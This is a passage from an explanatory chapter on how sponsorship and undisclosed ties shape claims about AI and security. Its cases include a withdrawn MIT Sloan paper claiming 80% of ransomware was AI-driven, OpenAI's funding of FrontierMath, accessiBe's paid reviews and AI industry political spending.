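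Some critics treat a company's profit motive as evidence that the threat it warns about is false. For a warning to lower a reader's belief in the threat from 50% to 20%, the company would have to be four times as likely to issue it if the threat were false as if it were real. A profit motive does not imply this, because a company that can make money from an imaginary threat can usually make at least as much from a real one.

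A company's actions can be better evidence than its statements. Withholding a finished model means losing sales, and a company would presumably be less willing to lose them over a threat it had invented. This evidence is weaker if the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway, or if withholding the model made customers want it more.

Critics who call a warning publicity are also making a factual claim, which needs evidence such as internal messages or a test that the product fails. Much of the comparison with GPT-5.5 relied on an early version of Mythos Preview, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed. The curl result has held up better, because the maintainers who assessed the model's findings knew the code and could compare those findings with what earlier tools had found. The result counts against the claim of a leap in finding flaws, but it does not affect the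 evidence on exploits.

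## Research produced with security vendors

A claim about danger can seem more trustworthy coming from a university than from a security company. In April 2025, two researchers from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a group at the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a paper with two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for measuring cyber risk. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. MIT Sloan took the paper down that autumn after security researchers ridiculed it.

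It was a working paper, a draft that universities publish before peer review. But it included the counts behind the 80%, so readers could work out where the figure came from.

### How eight groups became 80%

Siegel and colleagues reported 2,811 ransomware attacks and attributed 2,272 of them to eight criminal groups that they labelled "AI-enabled".

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited for the group | What the source covers |
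|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory, June 2023 | The group's methods before 2024 |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory, August 2024 | The group's methods |
| Akira | 314 | Article on a website about decrypting Akira's files | A forecast for 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory, May 2024 | The group's methods |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory, December 2023 | The group's methods before 2024 |
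| Cactus | 93 | Security company's blog post | How the company detected one infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's web page | An attack on one business |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report | A group "powered by AI" |

The counts add up to 2,272, which is 80.83% of 2,811. (The paper's main table swaps the numbers for BlackBasta and ALPHV, but this does not affect the total.)

Siegel and colleagues counted an attack as AI-driven if the group behind it was labelled as using AI, and they did not report checking individual attacks for signs of AI. A gang that used a chatbot to edit one ransom note would therefore have all its attacks that year counted as AI-driven. If AI played a part in a tenth of the eight groups' attacks, that would be about 227 attacks, or 8% of the total, and if it played a part in one in a hundred, the share would be under 1%. The paper contains no evidence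 to show whether 80% is more accurate than either of these figures.

The total of 2,811 also seems to cover only ten ransomware groups, not all recorded ransomware attacks. Later in the paper, Siegel and colleagues listed ten "AI associated" groups with their attacks in each year, and the 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The two groups missing from the table above are Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. Their 539 attacks are the remaining 19%, although the paper's heading describes both groups as associated with AI. If Siegel and colleagues had applied that label consistently, the share of attacks they attributed to AI would have been 100%.

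The authors also said in some places that the total covered 2024 and in others that it covered both 2023 and 2024. The total cannot cover both years, because their later table lists 4,534 attacks by the eight groups alone over that period. That table also lists 117 attacks by RansomHub in 2023, but the government advisory they cited for RansomHub dates the group's start to February 2024.

### What the footnotes support

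Four of the eight sources are advisories from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, and its partners. They cover three quarters of the attacks that Siegel and colleagues counted as AI-driven, but they do not report that the groups behind those attacks used AI. CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), the advisory on LockBit, describes the software flaws the group exploited and the tools and methods it used, and gives advice on defence. It was published six months before the first attack in the count.

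The Akira source is a prediction. According to its title, experts warned that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which doesn't justify counting the group's 314 attacks in 2024. Only the FunkSec source, by the security company Check Point, has a title that links the group to AI at the time of its attacks. FunkSec's 74 attacks are less than 3% of the total.

The authors may have had better grounds for some labels than these footnotes suggest. They also published a longer table of 29 hacking groups, citing a Microsoft post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub. But they never stated what a group had to do to count as using AI, and their examples suggest they required little. They called WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Both spread automatically through known flaws in Windows, as computer worms had done for decades.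 They also treated switching off antivirus software as a sign of AI, and credited the older malware families Emotet and Ryuk with "AI-like features".

The paper changed the meaning of another statistic it cited. Siegel and colleagues wrote that *AI-generated* phishing emails had risen by more than 1,000% since 2022. Their source was a press release from SlashNext, an email security company, whose title reports a 1,265% increase in *phishing emails* since the launch of ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have contributed to that increase, but the title does not attribute all of it to AI.

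### From working paper to news

The paper's title already used stronger wording than its main text, calling the attacks themselves "AI-Driven". The main text described 80.83% of attacks as "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", which is at least close to what the authors had counted.

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan then presented the stronger version to its own audience. Its co-director Stuart Madnick told attendees at its members-only conference in May 2025 that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to the group's conference summary, *AI and Cybersecurity*. Vidit Baxi, one of the paper's Safe Security authors, spoke on a panel the same day. In *Newsletter #59* (2025), the group wrote that the researchers had been "able to determine" the figure.

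Safe Security's marketing went further. *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* describes AI as "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations", then introduces the company's threat-tracking product and invites readers to book a demonstration. By then, the claim had changed from a gang supposedly using AI in some way to AI running the attack.

The number reached a wider public in September through an article on MIT Sloan's website. MIT Sloan has since rewritten the article, but *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, an Argentine blog post by Notaspampeanas, reproduced much of the original. According to the original's opening, researchers had examined 2,800 attacks and found that AI powered 80% of them. The word "examined" suggests that somebody had looked at each attack.

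Trade reporters added certainty that the data could not support. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that "this statistic isn't theoretical" and described criminals deploying AI agents that ran whole campaigns. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, reported that only 20% of attacks "remain non-AI-based". TechRadar made the same inference in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, and told readers to expect an even lower share in 2025. The lack of an AI label is poor evidence that a group avoided AI, and the supposedly AI-free fifth consisted of the groups Play and Medusa.

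The Financial Times also repeated the 80% figure. A security manager could therefore have seen it in a university newsletter, on a vendor's web page, in three trade publications and in a national newspaper, all relying on the same piece of evidence. A reporter with no technical knowledge could have found the main fault by asking how the researchers knew that AI was involved.

### The withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its findings "almost complete nonsense". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes his main objection, that the paper described almost every major group as using AI "without any evidence". He added that the claim was untrue of many groups. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, laughed at the paper's title and even more at its methods. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware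 gave misleading picture* describes the more useful criticism, that nobody could tell how the authors had established that AI was involved.

The tables and footnotes support this. Beaumont's statement that the groups do not use AI is harder to check, because it relies on private monitoring. Beaumont also slightly overstated one example, describing Emotet as not having existed "for many years" when it was still sending malicious email in 2023. This error does not weaken the criticism of the paper, which gave no evidence that Emotet used AI and did not include it in the count.

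Both news sites also reported that Google's AI search summary had rejected the 80% figure, and Techzine said the feature checks information automatically. Such summaries draw on web pages, which by then included the critics' posts, so the summary probably repeated their criticism.

MIT Sloan removed the paper and said the authors were updating it. It also changed the article on its website, which was originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, opens with experts warning that criminals regularly use AI. An editor's note explains that the article no longer refers to a working paper "being updated following recent reviews", but it does not include the removed figure or disclose that it was wrong.

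Michael Siegel, who directs the MIT group, replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These claims are much more modest than those in the paper he co-wrote, which had the 80% figure in its title and presented it as the result of data-driven research. If a way to measure AI use still has to be found, Siegel and his co-authors could not have measured it in April. Neither TechRadar nor Techzine carried a reply from Safe Security.

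When TechRadar reported the withdrawal, it mentioned that several outlets had cited the paper, but not that TechRadar was one of them or that the same journalist had written both stories.

### The ties to Safe Security

Beaumont thought the paper looked more like marketing than research, and critics soon pointed to links between its authors and Safe Security. According to Techzine, they claimed that two MIT professors sat on the company's board and that the company was funding the collaboration.

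The first part of that claim is partly right. Safe Security's Technical Advisory Board lists Siegel with an MIT title and Debayan Gupta as a cryptography professor, without naming Gupta's university. Siegel is a principal research scientist at MIT, not a professor. An advisory board gives a company advice and some prestige but, unlike a board of directors, has no legal control over it. Techzine attributes the funding claim to unnamed observers and gives no amount.

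The paper's title page listed Safe Security as the employer of two authors, but the paper did not mention Siegel's advisory role and had no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Safe Security's relationship with MIT was several years old. The company's *About Us* dates their joint research to 2018, and the World Economic Forum's company profile, *Safe Security*, credits the two with jointly developing the algorithms in the company's product.

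The recommendations could also help Safe Security. Siegel and colleagues advised executives to use automated, AI-driven estimates of cyber risk, which the company sells, and the source they cited was a company blog post about its own product. This doesn't prove that the company influenced the count, since academics without vendor ties also make bad counts. But a reader who knew about the advisory role would have had good reason to check the footnotes.

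### What criminals use AI for now

The critics showed that the authors had no basis for their figure for 2024, but not that criminals avoid AI. Their criticism is also not evidence about 2026.

One event from 2025 suggests that ransomware with AI built into it was still rare. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* describes a prototype that university researchers built and security analysts mistook for real malware. It could not work outside a laboratory. Analysts would hardly have treated it as the first of its kind if four attacks in five had already used ransomware with AI built in. But criminals can also use AI for other parts of an attack, such as writing the email that tricks an employee, without putting any AI in the malware.

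There is better evidence for this wider use. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its products, but it could read the criminal's sessions, whereas Siegel and colleagues inferred AI use from a gang's name. In early 2026, SANS, a security training company, described how criminals were using chatbots to negotiate ransoms at all hours and in the victim's language. ISACA's *AI-driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* describes Global, a now defunct ransomware group that advertised AI chatbots to the criminals who rented its tools. The advertisement shows that the group thought AI would attract customers, but not how often those customers used it.

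ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, also writes that AI lets state-backed hackers "automate up to 90% of intrusions". A hurried reader could take this to mean that AI automates nine in ten intrusions. The figure closely resembles Anthropic's November 2025 estimate that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work in one espionage campaign. If ISACA's figure comes from that estimate, it describes AI's share of the work in a single campaign, and it could easily mislead readers as the 80% figure did.

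In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which is probably the strongest evidence from 2026. As a government agency, it sees incidents from many victims and has no security product to sell, though warnings help it justify its budget. Like the other sources, its report supports the view that criminals now use AI regularly but does not give the share of attacks that involve AI.

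Even careful researchers would struggle to measure such a share. They would have to define AI involvement, draw a sample of incidents, and look for evidence in each. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an email. If researchers studied 200 attacks and found signs of AI in 30, good evidence against it in 50, and nothing conclusive in 120, they could report only that AI played a part in between 15% and 75% of the attacks, a range too wide to make a good headline but useful for showing readers how little was known.

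### Biased questions, biased counting and selective publication

The ransomware paper is an example of *biased counting*, in which researchers use a definition or method that pushes the result in one direction. A sponsor can also influence research by paying for studies whose likely answers suit it (*biased questions*) or by releasing only some of the results (*selective publication*). Checking the arithmetic can expose biased counting but will not usually reveal the other two, since each published study may be correct.

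The best evidence that sponsorship affects research findings comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60% of the other studies had found a benefit, about 76% of the sponsored ones would have.

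Poor methods do not seem to explain this, because the sponsored studies were generally no worse on standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Companies may have biased the comparison by testing their drug against too low a dose of a rival's, or left trials with unfavourable results unpublished. They may also have chosen to test products that were more likely to work, which would not be bias. The review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the favourable impression came from the write-up.

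These ratios would not apply to AI or computer security. Medical researchers usually register a trial before it starts, so outsiders can notice when a result isn't published. A security company that publishes only its most alarming analysis leaves no such record of its other analyses.

Technology research also has a disclosure problem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) used public records to look for ties between technology companies and researchers who published social media studies in leading journals. About half of the studies had a tie through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and most of these ties did not appear in the published paper. The studies with ties also tended to pay less attention to the effects of the platforms' own features. This pattern is consistent with industry ties biasing which questions researchers ask,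 but companies may instead have found it easier to work with researchers who already preferred other subjects.

A past grant is a weaker tie than a current one, and journals differ on how far back authors must disclose their ties. So an undisclosed tie in this study does not always mean that an author broke a rule, but a reader who relies on the conflict-of-interest statement will still miss many of the connections.

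### Which threats security companies report

Security companies learn about attacks mainly from their customers, and they choose which ones to write about. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined more than 600 public threat reports that security companies had issued over about a decade. Only around 13% discussed attacks on civil society, such as those against activists, journalists and human rights groups. The companies wrote mostly about sophisticated attacks on governments and large businesses, which can afford expensive protection.

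The authors compared these reports with work by independent research centres, which paid far more attention to civil society. One author, Ronald Deibert, directs such a centre, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. The Citizen Lab specialises in attacks on civil society, so its reports are selective too. Nobody knows the true mix of attacks, and the comparison can't establish it. But it does show that the reported mix depends heavily on who is reporting, and that a scholar who counts only company reports will underestimate the threat to people who don't buy security products.

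The same selection could exaggerate the role of AI even if every report is accurate. Suppose a company's customers suffer 1,000 attacks, of which 50 involve AI. The company publishes reports on 40 of these, because AI is new and clients ask about it, and on 60 of the other 950. A researcher who collects the reports will find AI in 40% of them, when the true rate is 5%. Adding reports from other companies would not help if those companies also favor attacks that involve AI.

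### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Undisclosed funding has also affected a well-known claim about what AI can do. In November 2024 Epoch AI, the research group that later reviewed the evidence on Mythos Preview, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred difficult problems that professional mathematicians wrote for it. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%.

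Epoch AI only then added to its paper that OpenAI had supported the project. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known this when they contributed. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. He acknowledged that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check the results.

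In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different model the previous December and had probably allowed it more computing power, and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems, so the gap between Epoch AI's score and OpenAI's higher one does not show that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for o3 with less computing power.

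In December, the benchmark appeared to come from a group with no connection to OpenAI, which had just done so well on it. The problems were as hard as Epoch AI had claimed, but readers could not weigh the result properly without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and seen most of the solutions. This mattered even if OpenAI never used the solutions. Epoch AI has since disclosed which parts of the benchmark OpenAI owns and which solutions OpenAI cannot see, so readers can now ask for scores on the problems whose solutions were withheld.

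## Paid reviewers, influencers and advocacy groups

Michael Siegel's advisory role at Safe Security is a material connection, meaning a tie between a speaker and a seller, such as a payment, job or gift, that could change how much weight an audience gives the speaker. Other people could check the counts in his paper, but paid reviewers and influencers often give only an opinion, and the audience has little way to judge it except by how independent they seem.

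Sponsors usually pay these speakers indirectly. A sponsor who wants people to believe something often hires an intermediary, such as a marketing agency, to find people who will say it. The sponsor or the intermediary supplies a script or a list of points to make. The speaker publishes the message under their own name, perhaps with a label such as "sponsored", and the audience sees only the speaker and any label.

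| Stage | accessiBe, 2020 | Build American AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A company selling AI software for websites | A nonprofit tied to an AI industry super PAC |
| Intermediary | A marketing company, for many of the reviews | SM4, an influencer marketing agency |
| Script | The company approved the text, and sometimes wrote or edited it | Chinese AI is a threat to Americans |
| Speaker | Web design blogs | TikTok influencers |
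| Label | None at first, then small print at the end | On one post, an advertisement label that did not name the payer |
| Audience | People choosing software | Voters |

Companies have legitimate reasons to use intermediaries, since few know which video makers their customers watch. Intermediaries also let a sponsor say truthfully that it did not know how they used its money.

### The reviews accessiBe paid for

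accessiBe sells a plug-in that is supposed to use AI to make websites usable by people with disabilities. It advertised that for $490 a year any business could meet the main international accessibility standard within 48 hours. One Facebook post mentioned the risk of being sued, so the company was also selling a kind of protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc* that these claims were false or lacked evidence. According to the FTC, accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked by hand.

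On September 25, 2020, the blog Webdesigner Depot published an apparently independent review of accessiBe's plug-in. The FTC alleged that accessiBe had paid $1,900 for the review and approved it before publication. The blog had also received the software for four websites in exchange for further advertising. Within four days, accessiBe was promoting the review on Facebook and Twitter as if it were independent. Four new customers on the standard plan would have covered the $1,900. A similar article on another design site cost $850.

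This was native advertising, paid content made to look like the editorial content around it. Because accessiBe could reject the text, a critical review had almost no chance of appearing, whether or not the software worked. The review's likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe hired a marketing company to produce many such reviews and push criticism further down Google's results.

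The FTC alleged in its complaint that accessiBe, or people acting for it, expressly asked some publishers to omit or remove "sponsored" labels, which some legal commentary on the case also mentions. In December 2020, after a reader complained, Webdesigner Depot told the company that it could no longer leave the label out. The blog did add a line at the end of the long review about its "web accessibility partner, accessiBe", which disclosed a relationship but not the payment. If accessiBe did ask for labels to be removed, it probably expected them to reduce its sales.

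accessiBe dropped some of its advertising agencies in 2022, but did not start checking old reviews until April 2023, five months after the FTC had notified it of an investigation. It agreed to pay $1 million. The FTC's commissioners accepted the proposed settlement 5–0, and they later approved the final order 3–0. The order requires accessiBe to disclose unexpected ties to people who endorse its automated products. Because the company settled, no court tested the allegations.

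### An offer of $5,000 a video

In May 2026, WIRED published an article by Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, about a campaign that had tried to recruit her. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes the article's main findings. SM4 was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI. An SM4 employee said the aim was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

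This claim of danger comes from the side of the debate that usually accuses others of exaggerating danger. Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future's leaders argue that America needs rapid development to beat China, so public fear of Chinese AI helps their case. The threat may still be real, but a viewer who wants to judge the video needs to know who paid for it, which the label "advertisement" alone doesn't show.

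A week before the WIRED article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" on a site called The Wire by Acutus to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. That could well be true, but working through an intermediary also makes it possible for a group to deny knowing what was done on its behalf.

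Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, this is worse than an unlabelled advertisement, because readers of the second account would have been misled about what critics of AI believe as well as about who was speaking. Obsolete's coverage of all this is by a writer who also has an interest, a forthcoming book on the subject, but it names its sources and quotes them at length.

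### The network around Leading the Future

Two political consultants launched the super PAC network Leading the Future in August 2025. Fortune (2025) describes Josh Vlasto as a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Zac Moffatt as chief executive of Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting and PR firm. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all $25 million that the main super PAC raised in the first quarter. That super PAC gave $5 million each to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

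Voters who see the resulting advertisements may not learn that they are connected to AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. An advertisement in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". A "Think Big" label is accurate, but a voter would have to search federal records to find the investors behind the name.

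Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in primary spending by Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, which wants stricter rules. They spent $21.3 million of this (42%) for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost his primary in June. The networks then mostly avoided contested races in the general election. Critics of the industry told Sledge that it had underestimated public hostility to AI.

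Even the federal records may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### How far OpenAI stands from the super PAC

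Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC and that Brockman and his wife Anna had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". The post criticised astroturfing, the practice of making a sponsored campaign look like a spontaneous public one.

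No public record contradicts the statement about donations, but the post left out the reported role of OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, in starting the super PAC. Obsolete quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies, and a WIRED report that he "helped set up" the group. Lehane told WIRED that he was no longer involved in the group's decisions. Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which makes them sound less personal.

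The evidence that OpenAI itself funds Build American AI is weaker. In June, the group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI denied it. Leamer should know who funds the organisation, but he may have meant the company's president. Outsiders can't confirm whether OpenAI is a funder without the nonprofit's accounts.

The distinction between OpenAI and Leading the Future may matter less in Washington than it does to OpenAI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. OpenAI's staff also objected. Semafor's headline on an article about internal messages was *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim,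 2026) reports that the Brockmans had promised $50 million in total. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October, Brockman had told employees he had no plans to give the second half and had called the matter "so much of a distraction".

### The children's safety coalition

OpenAI did directly fund a different group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for a California measure that would require AI companies to check users' ages and add protections for children. The San Francisco Standard reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI provided all of the coalition's funding, and that organisations had joined without knowing this.

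OpenAI's support for the measure was never secret. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that wrote the measure, announced it jointly with OpenAI on January 9. But the coalition's outreach messages and website did not mention OpenAI's role in the coalition. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* later called the coalition "sneakily backed", and Futurism called it a front group founded by OpenAI's lawyers. These reports could be misread as saying that OpenAI hid its support for the measure.

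The most detailed timeline comes second-hand from Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company with its own interest in debates about age checks. According to its summary of the Standard's report, February emails to child safety groups described the initiative as sponsored by Common Sense. OpenAI's name appeared in the fine print of a flyer that month but was gone by the public launch in March. Two of the fourteen member groups then resigned. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading" but stopped short of calling them lies. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment but had received none when it published.

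The child safety groups had to decide whether to trust the coalition, and those that joined would also be vouching for it to lawmakers, who would see their names on its list of members. Someone who knew of OpenAI's January announcement might have guessed who was paying. The groups that resigned evidently thought they should have been told.

### Money for groups that warn about AI

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and is tied to three super PACs. Anthropic explained why it wanted regulation, which it argued would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It did not mention that the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections.

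Many news outlets assumed that Anthropic's gift to Public First Action could be used to influence elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the restriction only in April, when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier articles. The undisclosed restriction made the group look as if it had more campaign money than it did. Transformer thought the ambiguity had probably helped Public First Action, because the group looked like a match for Leading the Future and might have attracted other donors.

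The restriction also limits election spending less than it seems to. US tax rules are typically interpreted as requiring this type of nonprofit to keep election work below half of its spending. Suppose such a group spends $60 million from other donors. Just under $30 million of that can go to elections. If it also spends a $20 million gift restricted to public education, its total spending rises to $80 million and the limit rises to just under $40 million. The restricted gift can therefore let the group spend up to $10 million more of its other donors' money on elections, if those donors allow it.

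Those figures are close to the real ones. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives that total as of the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. So roughly three quarters of the money had come from donors the group did not have to name. Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies, so its critics can fairly ask it for the same. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the term "dark money" for election spending by groups that do not disclose its source. Its count of more than $180 million from AI developers and leading industry figures includes both camps.

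| Payment | What became public, and when | What the audience lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders to Leading the Future, $25 million | Donors and amounts, in a federal filing in April 2026 | Any mention of AI in some of the advertisements |
| Build American AI to influencers, $5,000 a video | The offer, in WIRED in May 2026 | The payer's name on at least one post |
| OpenAI to the children's coalition, up to $10 million pledged for the measure | Support for the measure in January 2026; funding of the coalition in a later news report | OpenAI's name in emails and on the website |
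| Anthropic to Public First Action, $20 million | The amount in February 2026; the limit on its use in April | The limit, for two months |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, a further $20 million | The amount and the limit together, in July 2026 | How the group spent it |
| Dario Amodei to the Public First super PAC, $1 million | A federal filing in July 2026, for a gift made in May | The donor's name before the June primary |
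| Other donors to Public First Action, about $60 million by June | The total only | Every name |

Anthropic said in its July announcement that neither gift could be used to influence any election. But its chief executive, Amodei, faces the same question as Brockman on a smaller scale. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) points out that his personal money, unlike the company's, can pay for campaigns for or against candidates. Anthropic also has a political committee, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes as funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year.

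People worried about AI risk also pay for journalism and videos. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, funds fellowships that place reporters in established newsrooms. Its backers include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Tarbell names its main funders and says they have no influence over editorial decisions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and publishes the safety index described earlier, advertises grants for video makers who cover the subject.

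Such grants differ from SM4's offer if the recipient chooses what to say. A fellowship pays for months of reporting rather than one message, so the funder cannot easily buy a particular sentence. The funder can still influence which subjects get covered and choose people who already agree with it. Transformer, a Tarbell publication, is an encouraging case because its article embarrassed both Anthropic and the leading campaign for AI safeguards. But someone who reads a fellow's article or watches a funded video without visiting the funder's website learns about the money only if the newsroom or video maker mentions it.

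### Whether people notice a label

Most people overlook labels on native advertising. Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, showed 242 adults a sponsored article on a news page and varied the wording and position of its label. Fewer than 8% recognised the article as advertising. Recognition was higher when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used vaguer words such as "presented by". A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 60 people. About 90% looked at a label in the middle of the article, 60% at one below it and 40% at one above it. Readers may skip the top of a page because they expect banners there. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 20 people, but they suggest that a label in the usual place, above the article, is easy to miss.

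Amazeen and Wojdynski similarly found in *Reducing Native Advertising Deception* (2019) that about one in ten of 738 American adults recognised a sponsored article as advertising. So even a label that strongly affects the people who notice it has little effect on the audience as a whole. If 10% of readers notice the label and each becomes 20 points less confident in the claim, average confidence falls by two points. Webdesigner Depot's readers were professionals who knew the publication, and some of them did spot the advertisement, but without much help from the label.

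People who notice a disclosure generally become more sceptical. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of dozens of experiments. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise and resist advertising, and lowered their opinion of the brand and of the speaker's credibility.

*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) compared similar political advertisements from a candidate and an unfamiliar group. The group's version was more persuasive, but telling viewers about its donors reduced the advantage. This is the best reason to think that a name like "Think Big" helps a sponsor, and that a label naming the investors would help less.

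### Whether professionals discount funded research

Doctors take account of who paid for a drug trial. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American internists summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how well each trial was designed and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or nobody as the funder.

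| Comparison | Odds ratio for willingness to prescribe (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Well-designed trial v average trial | 3.07 (2.18 to 4.32) |
| Poorly designed trial v average trial | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.89) |
| Company funding v no funder named | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.94) |
| Company funding v NIH funding | 0.52 (0.37 to 0.71) |

If half of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, an odds ratio of 0.52 means about 34% would do so after an identical trial funded by a company. Naming a company as the funder reduced doctors' willingness to prescribe about as much as a poor trial design did.

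The doctors trusted company-funded trials less, even when the trials were rigorous. Some discount is reasonable, because the Cochrane review found that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often even when their methods looked sound. But readers who distrust all sponsored studies equally give companies less reason to pay for rigorous ones. The doctors also saw the funder's name in a short summary they had agreed to read, whereas the journalists who repeated the 80% ransomware figure had no statement about Siegel's advisory role to prompt similar caution.

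### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure can also change what the speaker says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely gave each student a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the students about this conflict of interest.

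| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
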